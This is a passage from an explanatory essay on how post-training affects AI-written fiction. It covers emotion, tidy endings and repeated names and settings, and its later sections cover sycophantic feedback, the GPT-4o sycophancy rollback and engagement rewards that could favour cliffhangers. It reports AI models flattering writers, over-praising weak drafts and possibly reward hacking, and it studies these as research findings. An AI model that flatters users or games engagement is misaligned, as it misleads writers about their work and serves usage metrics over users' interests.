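| Gemma-3-12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

Tuning lowered the share in all twelve comparisons, which is strong evidence against the idea that it generally makes fiction more heated. But only OLMo ended well below the human level. The other three models ended close to it on the *New Yorker* stories and above it on the other two collections, and Llama's continuations of amateur stories had more than twice as much conflict and surprise as the originals. So there is much better evidence that tuning reduces these emotions than that tuned fiction has less emotion than human fiction. These comparisons can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT, and Li and colleagues don't report sadness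 and warmth for the other models.

The results also vary with the kind of human story. When OLMo's final version continued *New Yorker* stories, 45% of its sentences were neutral. When it continued amateur stories from StoryStar, 39% were neutral, the same share as in the human authors' writing, so a reader of amateur fiction might notice little change in the amount of emotion.

The classifier adds more uncertainty, because it matched GPT-5.5's labels 66% of the time on 1,000 test sentences sorted into conflict, surprise and curiosity, neutral and everything else. Li and colleagues argue that such errors can only make the gap between human and model text look smaller than it is, because the same classifier labeled both. That holds only if it makes the same mistakes on both. If a model more often writes that a character's chest tightens where a person would write that she is afraid, the classifier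 could mislabel more of the model's emotional sentences as neutral.

The classifier was also poor at detecting some of the feelings most relevant to sentimentality. In the test set, it recognised one of 19 sentences labelled "caring" and none of the four labelled "grief", although it may have given some of them a related label from the same group. The figures for sadness and warmth are therefore less certain than they appear in the table.

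Sentence labels also don't measure how readers respond. A neutral sentence such as "He set two places at the table" can devastate a reader who knows that his wife has died. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers to rate the continuations, and they make no claim about quality. Asking readers to compare the SFT and DPO continuations of the same opening would show whether the lost surprise matters to them and which version they find more moving.

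Continuing a story is also easier to control than writing one freely, because the opening fixes the cast and the tone. Li and colleagues think free writing may show larger effects for that reason. The effects could also differ in kind, because a model that isn't given a subject may write about a dying parent far more often than *New Yorker* authors do.

### More even movement and a narrower style

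The other two measures concern variation. For the first, Li and colleagues turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. They measured the jump from each sentence to the next and calculated

unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps ÷ average jump

Four jumps of 1.1 give an unevenness of 0. Jumps of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.7 have the same average but an unevenness of about 0.31, because the passage stays near one subject and then leaves it abruptly.

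For the *New Yorker* stories, unevenness fell from 0.104 in the human text to 0.096 in the base model's, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO, where it stayed. The average jump was slightly longer in the final model's text than in the human text, so the drop reflects a steadier pace rather than smaller jumps.

One of their examples shows the difference. A snorkeller floats on gentle waves and wishes the moment could last forever. In the human version, a bell clangs from the boat for lunch. In OLMo's version, a shadow moves along the sand, her heart skips, and she hovers above the bottom until the shadow dissolves in the stirred-up silt. The model's version is more suspenseful, so a story that moves evenly can still have tension. At least in the printed passage, it also resembles the false alarm of the creaking door that turns out to be a cat.

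The last measure represents style by embeddings designed to ignore content. For *New Yorker* continuations, style varied from story to story six times as much in the base model's text as in human writing, 0.84 times as much after SFT and about half as much after DPO. Most of the drop from the base model to SFT may come from the instruction, since adding it to the base model's prompt also sharply reduced the variation in style on these stories.

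A better comparison uses the five continuations that each version wrote from the same opening, because it doesn't set one model against hundreds of authors. SFT reduced variation among the five to 0.83 of the base version's level. DPO, the preference-tuning step, more than halved that to 0.37, and it rose slightly to 0.43 in the final version. The differences between continuations from the three collections also almost disappeared. *New Yorker* fiction differs greatly in style from amateur fiction, but OLMo's final continuations of both were nearly indistinguishable on this measure and closer to the amateur stories.

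This narrowing is less consistent across models than the change in emotion. Gemma's style varied less after tuning in all three collections, while Llama's varied more in the workshop and StoryStar continuations.

### What researchers know about endings

A story told in calm sentences can still end on a rescue, a reconciliation or an unanswered question. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 stories from the Reddit forum r/shortstories with 4,400 by GPT-4o-mini and seven open models. These models are older than the ones people now use, and most are small. A language model judged each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites, including simple or complex and closed or open. A protagonist is "closed" if the ending settles every question about them.

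In Brei and colleagues' study, most human stories left the protagonist's arc open, while most of the models' stories closed it. IT之家's *AI 小说洞察* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, covered this under a headline saying that AI stories mostly end happily and leave no suspense, but the study measured neither happy endings nor suspense. A character's arc can also close with death, and the paper gives Fred Weasley, who is killed in the *Harry Potter* series, as an example of a closed character. IT之家 also attributes the pattern to AI safety policies, but the paper uses "play it safe" to mean tying up loose ends.

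Even the finding about closure is uncertain. In 100 hand-labelled stories, the automatic judge marked 25% of the protagonists as closed, while the annotators marked 41%. If the judge misses more closed endings in human stories than in the models' stories, the real gap is smaller than measured.

One story in the paper's appendix, apparently by a model, is closer to the behaviours that Baldo and colleagues listed. Socrates travels to 2075 to correct his historical reputation and throws a public forum into uproar. An archivist called Lydia tells him that people can learn from history without erasing it. He concedes at once, and the evening ends in harmony. If a model did write it, models not trained on LitBench's votes also write this kind of instant conversion, though one story can't show how often.

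Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) provide newer and larger evidence in *StoryScope*, the analysis behind 404 Media's report of over-explained themes and tidy plots. They had a model infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about every story. Two people checked 240 of its answers and agreed with 86% of them on average.

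| Feature | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Events resolve through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| How far a surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1–5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |
| Use of time jumps to delay revelations (1–5) | 1.96 | 1.68 |
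| Investment in characters before serious danger (1–5) | 2.76 | 2.99 |

Some of these differences have simple explanations. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words and the human authors about 6,400, so the models often had less room for a subplot. Editors had also selected the human stories, but not the models'. Because Russell and colleagues tested no base models, they can't show that post-training caused any of the differences.

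The models also end their stories differently. Gemini's endings were the tidiest, with long scenes after the climax. Claude tended toward quiet endings and often added an epilogue. GPT-5.4 was more likely to leave a reconciliation partial or ambiguous, and it subverted readers' expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models. All five had been post-trained, so post-training does not inevitably produce tidy endings.

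### Comforting readers and keeping them in suspense

The charge of manipulation covers two kinds of technique. Some techniques comfort the reader by resolving the story's tensions, as when the opponent apologises, the daughter accepts her loss, or the narrator explains what it all meant in a sentimental epilogue. Others build tension by threatening the characters or delaying an answer, as a cliffhanger does. Because the two kinds work in opposite directions, a reward that encourages one may well discourage the other.

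*Creating Suspenseful Stories* (2024) describes one way to build tension with a language model. The model gives a protagonist a goal and lists actions that might achieve it, starting with the most promising. Each action fails, and the next has to take that failure into account. Readers feel suspense as the reasonable options run out. If suspense is fair when it comes from real danger rather than a false scare, this method is fair, because every failure happens in the story and makes things worse for the protagonist. A writer could turn the same sequence into a cliffhanger by stopping before the last attempt.

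*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) also treats tension as something a user has to ask for. Its prompts tell a model to build uncertainty, escalate, offer partial relief and let the peaks stand out "instead of keeping every beat equally tense". The last instruction addresses much the same problem as the steady pace that Li and colleagues measured.

On the whole, the evidence suggests more comfort and less tension. The models in both studies of endings settle more questions, and surprise and curiosity fell in OLMo's continuations when preference tuning began. Fear is an exception. It ended slightly above the human level, and fear for a character is a large part of suspense. The classifier has no label for suspense, and it counts sentences without regard to their order, so it can't show whether fear builds towards a crisis or whether tuned stories follow fewer emotional arcs.

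None of these studies could have found many cliffhangers. Li and colleagues told the tuned models to continue each story "to its conclusion", Brei and colleagues asked for complete short stories, and the StoryScope prompts asked for short stories. A cliffhanger would have gone against at least the first two instructions.

How a model is rewarded probably matters more than any general taste for suspense. Someone rating a finished story can reward a comforting ending, but a cliffhanger may annoy her because there is no next chapter to read. A company that rewards continued use has the opposite incentive, as with companion apps that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. The lack of cliffhangers in short stories is therefore no evidence of what a model would write if its reward depended on readers asking for the next chapter.

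### Whether calm prose can be sentimental

Sentimental emotion is excessive or simplified. Li and colleagues' results are evidence against excess, at least for OLMo, because emotion that fills fewer sentences is less likely to be out of proportion. They don't rule it out, since a hundred-sentence story could have two sentences about a letter in which a dead mother forgives everything and 98 neutral ones.

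The case for simplification is stronger. Grief for a difficult parent usually includes some anger. If a continuation keeps the sadness and warmth but removes most of the anger, it makes the parent easier to mourn than she was, which is close to the idealization Savile objected to. The smaller share of morally ambiguous protagonists in StoryScope also suggests simplification, but the two findings come from different models, and nobody has shown that the same stories have both features.

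A tidy ending isn't necessarily comforting either. StoryScope's category for inner understanding or acceptance would probably include the forgiving letter, the shopping list, and a daughter who accepts that her mother never forgave her. Gemini, whose endings were the tidiest, set 88% of its stories in places that StoryScope classed as bleak and oppressive. A writer aiming only to comfort would be unlikely to choose such settings.

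The models' stories also did slightly more than the human-written stories to make readers care about characters before putting them in danger. This is some evidence against the suspicion that AI stories rely on unprepared appeals to emotion, although the question doesn't measure how good the preparation was.

It therefore seems fair to call much of this fiction "simplified", and plausible to call the stories that simplify in order to reassure "sentimental". Calling the fiction "manipulative" would require evidence that none of these studies collected, such as whether readers would mind if they learned what a story had left out.

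Omissions may be harder for preference tuning to correct than the excesses that Baldo and colleagues found. A rater who reads a tearful speech can object to it, but she may not notice that a daughter is never angry with her mother unless the other story in the comparison includes that anger.

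## Why tuned models keep telling the same stories

Repetition across a model's stories is another fault that a rater comparing two stories can't see. If a hundred people ask a model for a story and each gets one about a lonely lighthouse keeper, all hundred may like it.

### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave each of four models five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model that reasons before answering. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the setting "lighthouse", and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor.

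A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 56% of Claude's had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The models shared a stock of words but used different ones most often. Most uses of the name Elias came from Gemini, most uses of Mara from GPT and most uses of Elara from OLMo.

Human fiction doesn't explain these choices. The name Elias is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. On r/WritingPrompts, the forum whose votes trained LitBench's reward model, only 235 of 272,600 stories mention a lighthouse. That rarity may be why the policy Baldo and colleagues trained on those votes filled its stories with galaxies rather than lighthouses.

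A prompt with no details is the hardest test of variety, because the model has to supply everything in the story. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more detailed prompts, but they measured it only with simple ones.

### Tracing the lighthouses through the training data

OLMo's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The 11 words were rare in the web text used to train the base model. They were more common in the 78,958 stories used in post-training, especially in the later stages:

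| Training stage | Stories | Stories with one of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

The model could have learned to write these stories in the supervised stage, which has almost four times as many of them as the preference stage, even though their rising share seems to point to preference tuning. For the preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen texts. DPO learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected texts, so if the name Elara appears in 8% of both, training on the pairs would do little to make the model use it more often. The reinforcement stage rewards answers that the model writes itself, so the model may never have been trained to imitate the stories in that dataset.

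The gap between 3.8% of all post-training stories and 88.3% of the output is also less surprising because many of the training stories are fan fiction or adult material. Someone who asks for a story about a cartoon character won't get one about Elias. A fairer comparison would use only training stories that answer a request as open as "Write a story", where the 11 words could be far more common.

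Readers' taste had little direct influence on OLMo's preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which the chosen text came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected text from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. The developers wanted a strong contrast because, as *Olmo 3* (2025) reports, pairs in which both answers were good had brought no improvement.

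If Qwen3-32B wrote about lighthouses more often than the smaller model, DPO would have encouraged stories about lighthouses even if no one preferred them. Something similar may have happened with sycophantic agreement, which more than doubled in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after DPO. Human preferences could still have influenced the result earlier, through whatever preferences shaped Qwen3-32B.

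*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety OLMo models lost at each training stage, using sixteen answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. In the reasoning version, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO, the preference-tuning stage, removed only another 4%. In a version trained on broader data, the two stages removed 38% and 23%. Hamilton and Mimno used a reasoning version, so preference tuning probably did little of the narrowing in their OLMo model. The developers of the other three models don't publish comparable data.

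Other research also finds causes besides preferences. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning made stories less varied, and that larger models lost more variety. Yun, An and colleagues, in *The Price of Format*, found that the template a chat model puts around a user's request also reduces variety. But Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study of narrative generation by Peeperkorn and colleagues, which found that variety dropped most steeply during preference tuning with DPO. Preference tuning can therefore contribute much more to the loss of variety in some models than in others.

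Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's sixteen attempts at a story were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories. Both fully trained versions scored about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Readers comparing one pair of stories at a time might well have the same preference.

### A bonus for familiar text

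Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preferences themselves narrow a model's output because people tend to favour text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and write the reward for a text y as

r(y) = u(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here u is the text's real quality, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and α is the size of the bonus for familiarity. The best policy under a drift penalty multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β). The bonus contributes a factor of e^(α log π₀(y)/β), which equals π₀(y)^(α/β), so the policy becomes

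π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × e^(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1. If all the stories are equally good, the quality factor is the same for each, so their relative probabilities depend only on π₀(y)^γ. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the most common stories more common and the rest rarer.

A starting model that can write only three stories about the mother's house might write the forgiving letter 50% of the time, the shopping list 30%, and a story in which the daughter sells the house without going inside 20%. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, γ is 4. The fourth powers of the three probabilities are 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016, and dividing each by their sum gives 87%, 11% and 2% for the tuned model. The letter's share grows because it was already the most common story, and the shopping list's share would have grown in the same way if it had started at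 50%.

Sharpening can also turn a rare story into a frequent one. If a model writes one lighthouse story 3% of the time and each of 970 other stories 0.1% of the time, sharpening with γ = 2 raises the lighthouse story's share to 48%, because no other story is nearly as common. This could help explain how a small part of the training data comes to dominate the output, but it doesn't explain why the most common story had a lighthouse in it.

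Zhang and colleagues measured the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. People tended to rate the answer that was more probable under a base model as more helpful, and the estimated bias, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the two than an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival.

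In four further datasets, the preferred text was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. None was specifically about fiction, and GPT-4 rather than people judged one of them. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clumsy answer can be both improbable and less helpful, so part of α may reflect good writing.

A bigger problem with using the measured α to explain the collapse is that Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one), but their formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a story of 500 tokens, an α of 0.6 per token is equivalent to only 0.0012 for the whole text. With β at 0.2, γ then drops from 4 to about 1.006, and the letter's share rises from 50% to just 50.1%.

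The measurements are therefore good evidence that raters lean towards familiar text, but not that this tendency alone leads models to write thousands of lighthouse stories. An ordinary preference for one kind of story can narrow output much more. For example, 73% of readers preferred the forgiving letter, and after tuning with the same β of 0.2, it made up nearly all of the policy's output.

### Asking for several stories at once

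Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no further training. If a tuned model tends to return its most likely answer, a user can write a prompt for which that answer is a set of varied responses. In their method, the user asks for five responses, each with a probability, and can require every probability to be below 0.10.

Across poems, stories and jokes, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. A language model rated the poems from both methods as comparable in quality. People rated pairs of stories from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the average was 3.06 with the new prompt and 2.74 without it. For poems, the averages were 2.39 and 1.90.

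Tuning seems to leave much of the variety in the model, but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. Zhang and colleagues scored the variety of poems from each stage of Tülu 3, another open model. With ordinary prompts, the score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, but the new prompt kept it at around 30%.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same gap in a simpler task. When asked to pick evenly from a set of options, tuned models chose the same option over 94% of the time, although they could describe the even distribution. For stories, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found little improvement from two simpler remedies, negative prompts and a higher temperature, the setting that makes sampling more random.

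The printed examples suggest that plots may regain variety more easily than emotional imagery does. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", a model with an ordinary prompt wrote three stories in which Elara vanishes, her side of the bed is cold, and Liam is left behind. With the new prompt, it wrote stories about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

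Both ordinary versions of the poem about grief begin with tears that "fall hot and slow". The two from the new prompt begin differently, but all four poems include a chair, usually a vacant one. The chair may be well chosen in any one poem, but after four it starts to look like the forgiving letter, an image that fits almost any loss.

### Repeated plots and repeated feelings

Names and settings are easy to count, but we learn little about emotion from them. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) looks for repeated events instead. In one example, GPT-4 received most of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and wrote 100 continuations. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give it up and turns his back. Nothing similar happens in any of GPT-4's versions. The policeman recommends the second left in 50 of them and the second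 right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery.

Their measure, the Sui Generis score, divides a story into short segments. For each segment, a model writes 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story, and GPT-4 checks how many contain an event similar to the segment's. If a share p of the continuations from a point do, that point contributes −log p, which is 0.69 for 10 of the 20 and 3.0 for one. The score is a weighted average of these values, with more weight on continuations that start earlier in the story.

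Human-written stories scored much higher than stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3's scores rose only slightly when GPT-4 wrote the alternatives, so the two models were repeating each other's plots as well as their own. The clustering persists in newer models. When Russell and colleagues ranked stories by how rare their narrative choices were, human stories averaged the 71st percentile and AI stories the 49th.

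GPT-4's helpful policemen make Kafka's story more comforting, but policemen usually do give directions, so a model that wrote the most likely event would produce the same scene without any bias towards comfort. The endings aren't evidence of a comforting formula either. Xu and colleagues found that the models often rushed to a resolution and left suspenseful elements unresolved, whereas Russell and colleagues found tidy plots in newer models.

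The best evidence of an emotional formula comes from Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They asked GPT-4o mini 50 times for a "potential" story from each of 236 countries. In most of the 11,800 stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. The stories sanitize real conflicts, contain almost no romance, and favour nostalgia and reconciliation over tension.

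This is a formula for reassurance, and it fits the village occupations in the lighthouse study. But asking for a Norwegian or Ghanaian story encourages the model to draw on local tradition, which may explain some of the festivals. Rettberg and Wigers also studied only one tuned model and did not compare it with its base version, so they can't show that preference tuning produced the formula.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, addresses the cause more directly. It examines the type of opening a story uses and its emotional arc, meaning how its feeling rises and falls. Both became less varied even under training designed to preserve variety. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) developed one such training method in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*. It takes account of how much each story differs from others written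 for the same prompt.

The paper tentatively attributes the repeated stories to a form of reward hacking, in which training amplifies signals hidden in the preference data. Measuring variety by wording or general meaning could miss this repetition, because a hundred stories can have different characters and places while all moving from loss to acceptance. Karouzos and colleagues found that trained models' stories had more varied wording than the base model's even as their meanings converged.

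If a tuned model's stories keep following the same emotional arc, that is much stronger evidence of manipulative craft than if they keep using the same names, but it isn't sufficient by itself. The arc might be sentimental, or it might be a plain sequence of problem and solution that raters find easy to follow.

### Effective, safe or merely frequent

A device may keep appearing because readers respond to it, because it avoids trouble, or because the training data contains a lot of it. The easiest way to start separating these explanations is to compare how often the 11 words appear in the chosen and rejected responses in OLMo's preference pairs. If they are as common in the rejected responses, the pairs probably did not directly reward them.

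Researchers could test whether a lighthouse setting makes readers like a story more by moving the same stories to a bus depot, keeping the events and length unchanged, and asking people to choose between the versions. If readers split evenly, the lighthouse isn't why they like the stories. The same method would work for the empty chair or a reconciliation at a festival, though the replacement scene would have to be equally well written.

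Hamilton and Mimno suggest that safety may be the reason. Many of the stories in the post-training data contain adult content or copyrighted characters, so alignment may push models towards the most harmless stories. They did not test this. If they are right, replacing the risky stories with varied but harmless ones should make models write about lighthouses less often, even if every existing lighthouse story stays in the data.

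Testing whether a name recurs because it is frequent in the post-training data requires a different experiment. A developer could change every "Elara" in that data to "Doreen" and train the model again. If the model then used Doreen as often as it had used Elara, the repetition would come from the data and not from the name's effect on readers. Retraining without the roughly 3,000 stories that contain the 11 words would show whether the whole pattern depends on those stories.

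Even a device that affects readers isn't necessarily manipulative. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Hallmark films were highly uniform long before AI, and people who watch them generally know what they are getting. A woman who asks a chatbot for a story from her own country may not know that its plot is a formula. The story has the right landscape and festival, and she may be moved because it seems to be about her home. If she reread it beside ten stories from other countries with the same plot and still valued it, she would have no complaint about the formula. But if she felt cheated, her first response would have depended partly on a false belief that the story was particular to her country.

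## Flattery and cliffhangers when users supply the reward

Most of the raters described so far judged a story that somebody else had asked for and then moved on. Companies with popular chatbots can also collect signals from their own users at almost no cost. One signal is approval, often given through a thumbs-up button, from the person whose draft or idea the model is discussing. Another is continued use, when the person sends another message or comes back the next day. Approval could reward flattery, because the person judging the feedback also wrote the draft, and continued use could reward cliffhangers.

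### How a writer's pleasure becomes a training label

Suppose a man writes a story that ends with a letter of forgiveness and asks a model for feedback. The model could call the ending devastating, or it could point out that nothing earlier in the story prepares readers for the letter. A stranger might prefer the criticism because it is more useful. But the writer was hoping to hear that the story was finished, so he may give a thumbs-up only to the praise.

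A thumbs-up rates one reply instead of comparing two. A developer can still turn it into a score by training a reward model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up and taking the log-odds of that probability. If 60% of writers give the praise a thumbs-up and 40% give the criticism one, the scores are about +0.4 and −0.4, a gap of 0.8.

Developers usually combine several rewards. If the others favour the criticism by 0.5 and the thumbs-up score has weight w, the total gap in favour of praise is

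0.8w − 0.5

If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply and the drift penalty β is 0.2 as before, the trained policy flatters the writer 8% of the time when w is 0, 38% when w is 0.5, and 82% when w is 1. The writers' tastes are the same in all three cases, so changing w alone can turn a mostly honest critic into a mostly flattering one.

### Poems that the user claims to like

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether assistants adjust their feedback to please the user. Five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, commented on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. They then commented on the same texts when the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original. The assistants frequently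 gave warmer feedback when users said they liked or had written the text, and harsher feedback when users said they disliked it.

Some of that shift may be tact, since a good teacher also speaks more gently to the author of a poem than to a stranger. The test can't distinguish kinder wording from a higher opinion of the poem. A model wrote the poems and nobody rated them, so the test also can't show which version of the feedback was most accurate.

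Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features to see whether human choices encourage sycophancy. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful replies. Claude 2's feedback on arguments became more sycophantic during reinforcement learning, but it was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

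A later test with poems found a smaller effect of reinforcement learning. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), Starling-LM gave more positive feedback on 70% of poems when the user liked them and on 7% when the user disliked them. However, OpenChat-3.5, the model Starling's developers started from, was almost as sycophantic. Starling's reward model was trained on a synthetic dataset, so this result provides little evidence about what happens when writers rate feedback on their own work. Researchers still use the poem test, as in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026).

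### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because its responses were too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the same mechanism as the change in w above. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data.

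OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the reward, because a trial that measures approval will make a model that has learned to win approval look like an improvement. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have supported them, and it released the update because of the users' response.

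In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account mentions creative writing, although someone who shares a poem is at least as likely to want reassurance as someone who asks about a tax form.

### How much models over-praise

An honest critic must be able to recognise a bad draft and be willing to criticise it. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested recognition in *Help Me Write a Story* by damaging 326 very short stories. They swapped two sentences, deleted one, or translated the story into German and back ten times. Eight models then gave feedback on the damaged and original versions, and were told to call a story "perfect as-is" if they found no problems.

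GPT-4 called the story perfect in a quarter of its replies, and 60% of those stories were damaged. Three-quarters of all the stories were damaged, so GPT-4 called about 40% of the intact stories perfect and 20% of the damaged ones. GPT-3.5 hardly distinguished between them, calling about 50% of the intact stories and 41% of the damaged ones perfect. Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely called any story perfect.

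These models are old, and a model that misses a deleted sentence may have made an error rather than flattered the writer. Perfection is also hard to judge in a story of a few sentences. Human annotators agreed only slightly more than chance about whether a model was right to call a story perfect. But they also found that models often offered positive comments when a story had serious problems, as a flattering critic would.

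Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, tested newer models with a measure that takes merit into account:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

Users warrant more praise when their writing is better or when less ability is expected of them. For example, a child who solves an easy sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves the same one. By this measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise, as did about 30% of replies from two other models.

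Rates of over-praise varied widely by subject. Claude over-praised 0.3% of answers in chemistry and 41.9% in moral reasoning, where quality is harder to establish. The closest material to poetry in the test was a set of meaningless sentences that sound profound. Claude found a "poetic, contemplative quality" in one of them, "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance." Human annotators judged the praise excessive in about a quarter of GPT-5.4's and Claude's replies to such sentences.

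GPT-5.4 and Claude gave excessive praise more often when the user asked for an opinion, as people do when they share a draft. Adding "What do you think?" raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2% and Claude's from 10.0% to 13.9%.

Praise also tracked merit poorly. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the exchanges into ten groups by how much praise they warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise grew almost 200-fold, while GPT-5.4's praise grew only about fourfold. Writers can't use praise to tell a weak draft from a strong one if both get nearly the same amount. The study didn't include stories or real poems, and it didn't test whether preference tuning caused the excess praise.

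Removing all praise would be a mistake. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a feedback tool called Writor, whose users gave their highest ratings to its balance of praise and criticism. Its designers tried to avoid flattery by tying each compliment to something specific in the draft. Training can also reward useful criticism. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters gave the trained model's feedback one of the two lowest scores 7.5% of the time, compared with 14.6% for a Gemma model and 29.9% for a Gemini model. Those scores measured overall quality, so they don't show how much training reduced flattery.

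### Why continued use can reward a withheld ending

If a reader asks for another chapter with probability p each time she finishes one, she reads 1/(1 − p) chapters on average. Suppose p is 0.5 when chapters resolve their events and 0.7 when they end on cliffhangers. Her average would then rise from 2 chapters to 3.3 with cliffhangers. A company that measures success by chapters read would therefore reward cliffhangers, even if readers rated the resolved chapters slightly higher.

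This incentive is older than AI. Publishing platforms sometimes pay authors by how many pages people read (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, *AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). Preference tuning could apply the same incentive to every reply a model writes.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early system in which users supplied the reward. It was built at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The reward model learned from what users did after each reply. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages.

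The choice of K affects which kinds of suspense earn a reward. Suppose a chatbot ends its reply on a creaking door, the user asks what is there, the next reply reveals a cat, and the user leaves. With K at 1, the reply with the door counts as a success because one user message followed it, and only the reply with the cat counts as a failure. With K at 2, both count as failures. A higher K can therefore penalise a false scare, at least when the disappointment comes quickly. Irvine and colleagues found that 2 worked better than 1 and that higher values brought no further benefit, but they were trying to lengthen conversations, not make suspense fairer.

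They didn't retrain the chatbot itself. It wrote four replies each time, and the reward model picked one. They compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none, using separate groups of new users over thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
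| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The figures for returning users are uncertain by about 4.5 points each, but they suggest that keeping users in a conversation is a different goal from getting them to return the next month. Predicting only whether the user would continue produced the longest conversations and the smallest increase in returning users. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) similarly found that users of the chatbot Zo who had very long sessions had fewer of them. This is only a correlation, and people who talk for hours may differ from other users in many ways.

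Chai's users could separately show approval by giving replies up to four stars, but a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues didn't analyse what the winning replies said, so their results show that rewarding continued use works, but not whether suspense is the reason.

### Hooks at the moment of goodbye

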